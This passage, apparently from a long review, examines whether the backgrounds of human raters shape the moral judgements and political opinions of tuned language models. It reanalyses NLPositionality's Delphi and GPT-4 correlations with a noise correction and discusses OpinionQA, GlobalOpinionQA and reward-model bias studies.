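Several other explanations are possible. Juzek and Ward note that most of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT and that raters tend to be young, so the models may have accelerated an existing change. They also suggest that hurried raters treat formal vocabulary as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward could easily have missed this effect in their experiments, because they paid participants about $15 an hour and excluded those who answered too fast.

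The instructions raters receive may shape a model's English more than the raters' own dialects do. Ugwuanyi argues that developers tell annotators to reward correctness and consistency, which favours standard English whatever the annotators speak at home. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) tests whether American English is favoured at each stage from training data to generated text, using 1,813 matched American and British variants. Ugwuanyi also cites a 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Fleisig and colleagues, which found 19% more stereotyping and 9% more comprehension failures in responses to non-standard varieties than to standard American English. If models readily picked up their raters' English, the Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors who worked on InstructGPT might have narrowed that gap.

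## One test of Delphi and GPT-4 on the same judgements

OpenAI has published nothing about the raters behind GPT-4, the 2023 model it tuned by RLHF, so nobody can compare them directly with Delphi's. Researchers can still compare the two models' answers. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had volunteers judge everyday situations and measured how closely each demographic group's judgements matched those of Delphi, GPT-4 and the crowdworkers who labelled Social Chemistry, the source of most of Delphi's training data.

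NLPositionality concludes that datasets and models align mainly with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. But some groups gave far fewer ratings than others, and this alone could explain much of the pattern, including most of the difference between white and Black Americans.

### How the comparison worked

The volunteers came from LabintheWild, a website where people take part in unpaid experiments to learn about themselves. The researchers advertised this one as "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" Each participant rated up to 25 situations from Social Chemistry on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The 612 participants gave 11,294 ratings of 300 situations, an average of 38 per situation.

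Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each situation. On a scale where −1 is "bad" and 0 is "okay", women gave "telling a woman what to do" an average of −1.33 and men gave it −0.38. They then correlated each group's averages with three sets of answers to the same situations: the original Social Chemistry labels, Delphi's output, and the answers GPT-4 gave without seeing any worked examples.

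The correlation, Pearson's $r$, is 1 if the group's averages and the model's answers rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It doesn't measure how strict the group or the model is overall. If Brazilians rated every situation exactly one step more harshly than Americans, both groups would have the same correlation with GPT-4.

The researchers chose only situations that Social Chemistry's workers had marked as controversial, meaning the workers expected about half the public to agree. Differences between groups are therefore probably larger here than for everyday acts in general. Delphi had probably seen many of these situations and their labels in training.

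### Which groups the models matched

The table gives some of the published correlations. "Agreement" is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone in a group gives the same ratings and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Group | Ratings | Agreement | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where people had lived longest* | | | | | |
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
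| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic countries | 316 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| *Education* | | | | | |
| College | 4,489 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| *Ethnicity (US only)* | | | | | |
| White | 3,102 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
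| Asian | 1,160 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Latino | 314 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Black | 465 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

At first sight, Delphi's critics seem right, and GPT-4 seems to have the same skew. Both models agree much more with people from English-speaking countries than with people from Latin America, and more with white Americans than with Black Americans. Santy and colleagues also point out that Social Chemistry's labels match the views of people like its annotators, who were mostly white, educated and American.

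Several results don't fit this account. Delphi matches the Baltic countries most closely, at 0.72, although its crowdworkers were nearly all American. GPT-4 matches the Confucian group (China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) as well as it matches English speakers, and better than it matches Germans and Scandinavians, so "Western" is a poor description of the groups it matches best.

The Baltic result may be a fluke. Each person rated up to 25 situations, so the 140 Baltic ratings perhaps came from six to eight people. When Santy and colleagues grouped people by where they lived at the time instead of where they had lived longest, Delphi's correlation was 0.65 for both the Baltic and the English-speaking countries. The Latin American ratings probably came from 11 to 15 people, which is also a weak basis for concluding that Delphi matches Latin Americans' judgements poorly.

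### How a shortage of ratings lowers a correlation

When a group's average comes from only a few ratings, one volunteer who misreads a situation or has an unusual dislike of church weddings can move it away from the group's typical view. This pulls the correlation towards zero, even if the model matches that typical view perfectly.

Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how reliable an average is. Suppose each rating is the group's true average for that situation plus a personal deviation, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the variance that comes from true differences between situations. Averaging $k$ ratings divides the variance of the personal deviations by $k$, so the average has reliability

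$$R_k = \frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_k}$ then estimates what it would have been with unlimited ratings. Santy and colleagues did not make this correction, so the corrected figures below apply it to their published results, using the agreement column in place of $\alpha$.

English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per situation. The reliability of their averages is 0.97, and the correlation with Social Chemistry hardly moves, from 0.76 to 0.77. The result for Latin America depends heavily on how its 281 ratings were distributed:

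| Ratings per situation rated | Reliability | Corrected correlation | Gap from English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.78 | none |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Latin Americans gave 281 ratings, which seem to have covered only about 55 of the 300 situations, at about five ratings each. The number of situations can be worked out from the published $p$-values, because the $p$-value of a correlation depends only on its size and the number of points. For Latin America and Social Chemistry, the correlation is 0.45 and the published $p$-value is 0.025, after multiplication by 49 to allow for the number of tests. The original $p$-value was therefore about 0.0005, which requires about 55 situations. The $p$-values for Delphi and GPT-4 imply the same number. With five ratings per situation, allowing for noise shrinks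 the gap from 0.31 to about 0.24. If the ratings had been spread over all 300 situations, at about one each, the whole gap could have been noise.

The same method gives corrected figures for the other groups.

| Group | Situations covered | Ratings each | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 300 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Confucian countries | 85 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
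| Baltic countries | 41 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Protestant Europe | 125 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| African-Islamic countries | 64 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Latin America | 55 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| White | 295 | 11 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Asian | 282 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Latino | 187 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Black | 240 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The differences between ethnic groups in the US mostly disappear. The gap between white and Black Americans falls from 0.12 to 0.02 for Social Chemistry, from 0.11 to 0.03 for Delphi, and from 0.13 to 0.03 for GPT-4. The only noticeable gap left is GPT-4's between white and Latino Americans, at 0.08. Delphi's crowdworkers were overwhelmingly white, but these results show little sign that its judgements suit white Americans better than Black Americans.

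Latin America is the only group still well below the rest for Social Chemistry and Delphi, and even its gap is uncertain. The corrected gap is 0.24, but with only 55 situations, sampling error alone puts the 95% interval from about zero to 0.5. Those situations may also have been unusual in some way. A fairer test would compare both regions on the same 55 situations, using five randomly drawn English-speaking ratings for each situation.

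### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes that each group's ratings were spread evenly over the situations it covered, that the volunteers were independent, and that Krippendorff's alpha is the reliability of a single rating. Alpha has several versions, and one that counted "bad" and "very bad" as a complete disagreement would be too low for this purpose. That would make the corrected correlations too high, especially for groups with few ratings.

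Low agreement may also reflect real disagreement. The African-Islamic group, whose agreement of 0.20 is the lowest in the table, combines countries as different as Albania, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. If Indonesians and South Africans judge these situations differently, their average is still harder to estimate from a few ratings, so the formula works as intended. But it then estimates how well a model matches the average of a mixed group. Delphi could match one country closely and another poorly and still have a corrected figure of 0.66.

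The website could also have influenced the ratings. After each answer, participants saw how the AI and other people from their country had responded. Someone who kept seeing milder verdicts than their own might have softened their next one, which would have increased their agreement with their compatriots and perhaps with the model.

More ratings from the same kind of volunteer would not make the sample representative. The volunteers had internet access and had chosen to take a test about AI and morals, and people under 30 supplied about two-thirds of the ratings. The situations were also in English. Mexicans who choose to take an English-language test about AI are probably closer to American opinion than most Mexicans are, so the study may understate differences between countries.

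### Comparing GPT-4 with Delphi

Noise distorts a comparison of two models on the same group much less than a comparison between groups, because the correction for noise divides both models' correlations by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. GPT-4's correlation is 1.21 times Delphi's for English-speaking countries, 1.28 times for Confucian countries and 1.15 times for Latin America, but 0.99 times for the Baltic countries and 0.96 times for African-Islamic countries.

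If a more international rater pool had moved GPT-4's judgements towards those of people outside the English-speaking countries, its advantage over Delphi should be greatest there. Only the Confucian group clearly fits that prediction. The ratios for the small groups are imprecise. The models also differ in much more than their raters, since GPT-4 is far larger than Delphi and learned from far more text.

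Santy and colleagues grouped countries by the cultural regions of the World Values Survey, which place the Philippines with Latin America. Filipinos were one of the two largest nationalities among the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey. If GPT-4 had a similar rater pool and took on the raters' moral views, it might correlate well with the Latin America group. Instead, that group ties with the African-Islamic countries for GPT-4's lowest correlation. This doesn't support the idea that hiring raters in Manila makes a chatbot's moral judgements like those of Filipinos. The evidence is weak, though, because GPT-4's raters may have been different people and only a few of the volunteers can have been Filipino.

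The comparison by native language has more data. Volunteers whose first language wasn't English gave 2,157 ratings, about nine for each of roughly 245 situations. The table shows the gap between their correlation and native speakers'.

| | Gap as published | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Delphi | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

By this measure, GPT-4 is slightly less skewed towards native English speakers than Delphi is, and neither is skewed by much. Any argument that RLHF reproduced Delphi's skew depends mainly on the data for Latin America, which are sparse.

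### Everyday norms in newer models

GPT-4 is now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the same 300 situations with models from 2025 or 2026. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) come close in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, made by combining 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, with ten situations. A typical average came from 54 ratings, about ten times as many as for the Latin American averages in *NLPositionality*.

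Most of the study tests models' knowledge of other cultures. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in a named society. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey's averages did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies would be more accepting of a given act. The correlation across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after a Spearman-Brown correction. GPT-5 predicted these differences well for kissing (0.62) but barely at all for talking (0.07). These correlations aren't comparable with those in *NLPositionality*, because they compare societies on one scenario, whereas *NLPositionality* compares scenarios within one group.

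In the part of the test most similar to *NLPositionality*, the models rated the scenarios without being given a society's name. For three of the four models, the ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest. This looks like the American default that critics of both Delphi and chatbots describe.

But the models' default answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how closely their actual ratings matched each model's default answers, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The defaults seem to reflect the models' predictions of how Americans would answer, and several other countries' actual norms fit them better. The first comparison alone suggests that these models share American norms, but the second supports that conclusion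 much less strongly.

The models also made larger errors for less developed societies. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. The survey's own sample was skewed, with students making up about 70% of respondents in the average society, but results from students alone were nearly identical to those from the full samples.

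### Later tests of race and education

In Santy and colleagues' second task, 484 volunteers judged whether 300 short texts were hate speech. GPT-4's correlations were much lower than in the first task and hardly varied by ethnicity (0.38 for white, 0.37 for Black and 0.39 for Asian Americans).

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these ratings with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. It compared each model's label with each individual's rating instead of a group average, so that small groups would not score lower just because they were small. All three models agreed slightly less often with white, male and college-educated volunteers, the opposite of what *NLPositionality* would suggest. On two other datasets, covering offensive comments and impolite emails, the models tended to agree more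 with white raters.

The differences were small in every case. The estimated probabilities of agreement with any group ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, and the level of disagreement among people about a text predicted agreement far better than their group did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers use models to label text. That seems too strong for four English-language datasets, especially as the analysis combined everyone who wasn't white into one group. If a model matched Asian raters well and Black raters badly, the two effects could cancel out in the combined group.

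*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result with about 220,000 ratings from five datasets. Race affected how well models matched raters, but inconsistently. Text difficulty, raters' sensitivity to offence and agreement within groups explained more of the variation than demographics did. The correction above includes agreement within groups, so this finding is another reason to distrust *NLPositionality*'s uncorrected rankings.

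Small differences can still add up if they consistently favour the same people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models' and people's judgements of what is legally reasonable. Models rarely aligned strongly with a demographic group on individual questions, but the researchers could detect differences when they pooled the questions and models.

The strongest recent evidence of a racial skew comes from *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate how intimate, offensive or polite texts were. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the distribution of each group's actual ratings. Unlike a comparison of averages, this method can distinguish a group whose ratings cluster in the middle from one whose ratings split between the extremes.

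Occhipinti and colleagues' score runs from 0 to 1 and falls as more probability has to move, or has to move further along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. With no demographic information in the prompt, the models best matched white and college-educated raters and showed almost no difference between men and women. They repeated the comparison with equal numbers of raters per group, which addresses the main weakness of *NLPositionality*. Two of their three tasks use the offensiveness and politeness ratings on which Brown and colleagues found that models agreed more with white raters, so the two studies are not fully independent.

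Telling a model whose view to take didn't reliably bring its ratings closer to that group's. One comment was a complaint about laws restricting what women can do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Across the three tasks, such instructions tended to move models towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups.

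*LLM-as-a-Demographic* also compares models before and after instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train them to follow requests, often with preference data. The average gap between white and Black raters was 0.089 before tuning and 0.047 after. Tuning may not have halved the skew, because it also makes a model's probabilities more concentrated, which can change the score by itself. But every untuned model already matched white raters better than Black raters, before any training on preference data. At least in these models, that skew must have begun with the text they were first trained on.

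## OpinionQA and the opinions of tuned models

Researchers who test only finished chatbots can mistake a skew that came from internet text for one that came from raters. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared untuned and tuned models on the same opinion polls. They found that OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, and they noted a resemblance to the labellers in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, though that resemblance is weaker than it looks.

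All nine models in the study are now obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest. Researchers still use the test, though, and they haven't settled what causes the lean.

### From a poll question to a score

OpinionQA is a test made up of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover subjects from abortion to how often people worry about debt. Pew also recorded details such as each respondent's age, income, religion and party, so Santurkar and colleagues could compare a model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups as well as those of Americans in general.

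The model receives a question with lettered answers, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each letter coming next. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The model's log probabilities were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount" and below −13 for the other two answers. Exponentiating these and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 55% for the first answer, 45% for the second and almost nothing for the others. The researchers leave out the "refused" option and compare refusals separately.

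They then measure how far the model's distribution is from the public's, using the Wasserstein distance. Like Occhipinti and colleagues' score, this depends on how much probability has to move and how far along the scale. For $N$ ordered answers it equals

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \left| F_{\text{people}}(i) - F_{\text{model}}(i) \right|$$

where $F(i)$ is the share choosing one of the first $i$ answers. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so a model's opinion representativeness over a set of questions $Q$ is

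$$R = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \left( 1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q - 1} \right)$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four answers to a question, and a model gives the same answers 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the people and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the model. The gaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to a distance of 1.0, and the score is $1 - 1/3$, or 0.67.

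Other models would score as follows against the same people.

| Model's answers | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% (the public's shares reversed) | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% (always the most popular answer) | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 25% each | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0 | 1 |

A model that always gives the public's favourite answer scores no better than one that gets public opinion backwards, and a model that picks at random scores higher than both. The score therefore depends on both which answers a model favours and how evenly it spreads its probability.

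### How the nine models scored

Four of the models were trained only on internet text, and five were also tuned on human feedback. The table shows how closely each model matches selected groups. The column for all Americans is not directly comparable with the others because its scores come from a check in which the researchers shuffled the order of the answers.

| Model | Tuned | All Americans (shuffled) | Conservatives | Liberals | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
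|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI21 Labs* | | | | | | |
| j1-grande | No | 0.809 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| j1-jumbo | No | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.792 | 0.828 | 0.797 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Yes | 0.801 | 0.780 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.790 |
| *OpenAI* | | | | | | |
| ada | No | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| davinci | No | 0.804 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-ada-001 | Yes | 0.656 | 0.707 | 0.696 | 0.709 | 0.698 |
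| text-davinci-001 | Yes | 0.666 | 0.707 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | 0.710 | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003 | Yes | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |

With the answers in Pew's order, davinci scored 0.791 for similarity to Americans overall, and text-davinci-003 scored 0.700. The average demographic group scored 0.949 on the same measure, and the least typical group scored 0.865. Santurkar and colleagues say most models are about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

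"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" concludes that tuning made OpenAI's models less representative and moved them towards liberals and people with high incomes. For text-davinci-003, that shift was only relative, because it matched all 60 groups worse than davinci did. Its match fell by 0.053 with liberals and by 0.090 with conservatives. Not all of OpenAI's tuned models lean the same way. Text-ada-001 matched conservatives better than liberals, and text-davinci-001 matched low earners better than high earners.

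The best-scoring model was ada, which has 350 million parameters to davinci's 175 billion. It seems unlikely that the smallest model had learned the most about Americans' opinions. A weak model that spreads its probability almost evenly across the answers would score well, as the 25% row in the earlier table shows, and would score best with groups whose opinions are mixed. This may also be why the untuned models matched moderates so well.

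Santurkar and colleagues report that every model poorly represents people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers. However, text-davinci-003's worst match was with people who call themselves very conservative (0.661).

The lean also varied by subject. For example, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003's closest group overall was also its closest on a given topic 57.5% of the time, averaged across traits such as income and ideology.

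### Concentrated answers and steering

Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas people disagree even within their own party. To test whether it was giving some group's most common answer, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution until nearly all the weight was on that answer, then compared the models with these exaggerated groups on contentious topics. Text-davinci-003's answers were close to those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than any real group of Democrats would give him.

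Concentrating a model's answers on one option can look like a political shift. In an invented example, 60% of liberals and 45% of conservatives answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and an untuned model says yes 52% of the time. It scores 0.92 with liberals and 0.93 with conservatives. If tuning makes the model always say yes, the scores fall to 0.60 and 0.45. The model now seems much closer to liberals than to conservatives, though its preferred answer hasn't changed.

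Tuning with a weak penalty produces this kind of concentration even when the rater pool is perfectly balanced. Such tuning can't be the whole explanation, because text-ada-001's scores fell by about 0.10 with both liberals and conservatives, and the model gained no liberal lean. But the tuning could have amplified a slight lean already in davinci's successors.

Later models also lacked variety. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the preferences of 21 then-leading models varied much less than those of 15,000 people in five countries.

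Santurkar and colleagues also tried to steer the models by telling them which group to imitate. They used 22 groups and 500 questions on which those groups often disagree. Each question came with the group's identity in one of three forms: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short self-description, or an instruction to pretend. Most models improved modestly, but the differences between groups remained. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.773 when imitating liberals and 0.748 when imitating conservatives. These figures overstate how well steering would work for a user, because the researchers took the best of the three forms for each question, and no user could know in advance which that would be.

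### GlobalOpinionQA and the world outside the United States

OpinionQA can't show whether a model is too American, because all its respondents live in the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built an international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Its 2,556 questions come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys (2,203) and the World Values Survey (353). The team tested a single model, which Anthropic had tuned with RLHF and a written constitution.

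Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far two distributions are from their average. The score doesn't take the order of the answers into account, so a model that answers "agree" where people answer "agree strongly" scores as low as one that answers "disagree strongly". The scores aren't comparable with OpinionQA's.

The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because both the training text and the human feedback were mostly in English. They describe the raters as mainly North Americans who roughly matched the US Census, but the share of graduates among the raters was twice that of the population. An explanation based on raters doesn't easily account for the South American countries, since few of the raters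 can have come from there.

The model's answers could still differ widely from those of the people they most resembled. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a named country would answer. This made its answers more similar to those of people in that country, but sometimes the answers reflected a stereotype. For example, around 31% of both Americans and Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

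### Do OpenAI's labellers explain the lean?

Santurkar and colleagues write that the groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best "line up" with the InstructGPT labellers, whom they describe as mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated. In a footnote, they warn that this doesn't show their method can identify labellers' demographics, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models.

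If the model took on its labellers' views, its opinions should have shifted towards those of groups that resemble them. The table uses the published scores to show how much better each model matched one group than another.

| Comparison | davinci | text-davinci-003 | What OpenAI's survey recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates over people who did not finish high school | −0.026 | +0.032 | 17 of 19 had a degree |
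| Ages 18–29 over 65 and older | +0.025 | +0.002 | 14 of 19 were under 35, none 65 or older |
| Asian over white | +0.008 | +0.009 | 10 of 19 chose Southeast Asian, 6 white |
| Liberals over conservatives | +0.001 | +0.038 | Not asked |
| Income $100,000 or more over under $30,000 | −0.024 | +0.016 | Not asked |
| Atheists over Roman Catholics | −0.033 | +0.012 | Not asked |

The education results fit the hypothesis, but the age results don't, because davinci matched young people clearly better than old people and text-davinci-003 showed almost no such gap. A shortage of older labellers therefore can't explain why models match older people poorly, since the gap was larger before tuning. The small advantage for Asian Americans stayed the same, although they may be a poor stand-in for freelancers in Manila or Dhaka.

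OpenAI's survey didn't ask about politics, income or religion, where some of the clearest shifts occurred. Its other results suggest that the raters' views are an unlikely source for a shift towards wealthy Americans and atheists. Freelancers in the Philippines and Bangladesh rarely earn $100,000 a year, and both countries are much more religious than the United States.

### Other possible causes

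Davinci and text-davinci-003 differ in their base models as well as their tuning. Santurkar and colleagues list text-davinci-002 as built on another model, code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 as an improved version of text-davinci-002. Some of the shift could have come from the new base model. Text-davinci-002, which was trained on demonstrations without a reward model, already matched liberals better than conservatives by 0.019, half of text-davinci-003's lead.

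AI21's two models may offer a cleaner comparison, since j1-grande-v2-beta is a tuned version of j1-grande. J1-grande matched conservatives better than liberals by 0.014, while the tuned version matched liberals better by 0.008. The overall score barely changed between the two models, so concentration is an unlikely cause. This suggests that tuning can produce a modest liberal shift, but AI21's documentation is incomplete, and Santurkar and colleagues say that j1-grande may also have had some tuning.

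*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the base model affects the reward model. The researchers compared ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, having each score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" When the same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

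Across the ten models, those built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in Llama and Gemma themselves, including untuned versions. When they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference was surprisingly durable. One-word answers differ greatly from opinions on gun control, but raters' backgrounds can't explain a difference between models that learned from the same raters.

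*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect. Reward models tend to rank text from their own base model higher than other reward models do, even after allowing for differences in training data.

The lean may also come from demonstrations rather than preference choices. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced models' stances through tuning and found that supervised learning on example responses largely determined them. Later training on widely used preference datasets changed them little, because the chosen and rejected responses expressed similar values. A rater can't teach a model a political preference by choosing between two responses with the same politics. The study also found that preference data can shift a model's values when the responses differ more.

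Durmus and colleagues found something similar when they varied how much RLHF their model received. To their surprise, they saw no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled.

OpenAI's staff could also have caused the liberal lean through their choice of raters and rules. If the researchers were mostly liberal, their screening test could have selected liberal raters of every nationality, which would explain how a largely Asian pool could teach a model the views of liberal Americans. Instructions to mark down biased or toxic responses could have a similar effect whatever the raters' own politics, and so could a company policy on which example answers to include. No published data can separate these explanations for text-davinci-003.

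### Experiments that change one thing at a time

A researcher could separate the causes by training sets of models that differ in only one respect.

| Suspected cause | What to change, keeping everything else the same |
|---|---|
| Base model | The model that the developer starts from |
| Raters' backgrounds | The population that raters come from |
| Written instructions | The guidelines, randomly assigned within one pool |
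| Screening | Whether candidates must agree with the researchers |
| Developer policy | The example answers and rules that the company supplies |
| Loss of variety | The strength of the penalty in tuning |

Each comparison would need several training runs, because two models can differ by chance. The raters would have to judge the same set of responses, and those responses would need to differ from one another in the opinions they express.

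Ali and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of raters' backgrounds. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses on subjects related to gender, then used the ratings to tune seven models of different designs. Each comparison kept the base model fixed and used equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared, which were liberals and conservatives, women and men, and white and Black participants. Another model, GPT-4o mini, scored the tuned models' responses for toxicity and emotional awareness.

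Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. All three differences were statistically significant.

Tuning on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. The researchers' way of handling disagreement also mattered more than that difference, since taking a majority vote instead of keeping every rating cut the reduction to 0.158. For emotional awareness, the gap between liberal and conservative raters was more than half of the 0.083 improvement from tuning on everyone's ratings. So the makeup of the rater pool can matter a good deal when the total effect of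 tuning is small.

The experiment is good evidence that raters' backgrounds can affect how a finished model behaves. It does not show that one group's raters are better, because GPT-4o mini's standard for emotional awareness may simply match that of liberal or white raters. It also didn't test the kind of opinions Pew polls ask about, so it can't show that raters caused the lean in OpinionQA.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) looked for the lean in the reward model itself. The study gave seven open reward models 493 questions from OpinionQA and converted their rewards for the possible answers into probabilities. The models best matched people in the American South with less formal education, and also matched people on low incomes well. If raters had passed on liberal, educated views, the models should have matched liberal, educated groups instead. The ranking of groups was fairly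 consistent across the seven models (average rank correlation 0.67), and prompting did not reliably steer them towards other groups.

These are nearly the same groups that ada and the other untuned models matched best. The reward models could have inherited the pattern from their base models, or they could have given similar rewards to every answer, which would produce a flat distribution and favour groups with mixed opinions. Either way, the results don't support the idea that reward models generally pick up a liberal lean from their raters. But the seven reward models did not include OpenAI's, so the results don't rule out that text-davinci-003 got such a lean from its raters.

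### Are forced multiple-choice answers meaningful?

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, and Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that the answers to such questions reveal little about how a model behaves in ordinary use. They tested ten models on the Political Compass Test, a website questionnaire. It has 62 statements, offers no neutral option, and places people on an economic scale and a social one.

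Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, never gave a usable answer when they were not told to choose an option. Even the most compliant model gave unusable answers about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides. On OpinionQA, by contrast, text-davinci-003 gave only about 2% of its probability to the refusal option. Measuring the probabilities of the answer letters may therefore miss the even-handed reply a user would see.

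Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and its overall position moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Models also gave different answers when they could respond at length. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the ways people are likely to use them and limiting conclusions to those uses.

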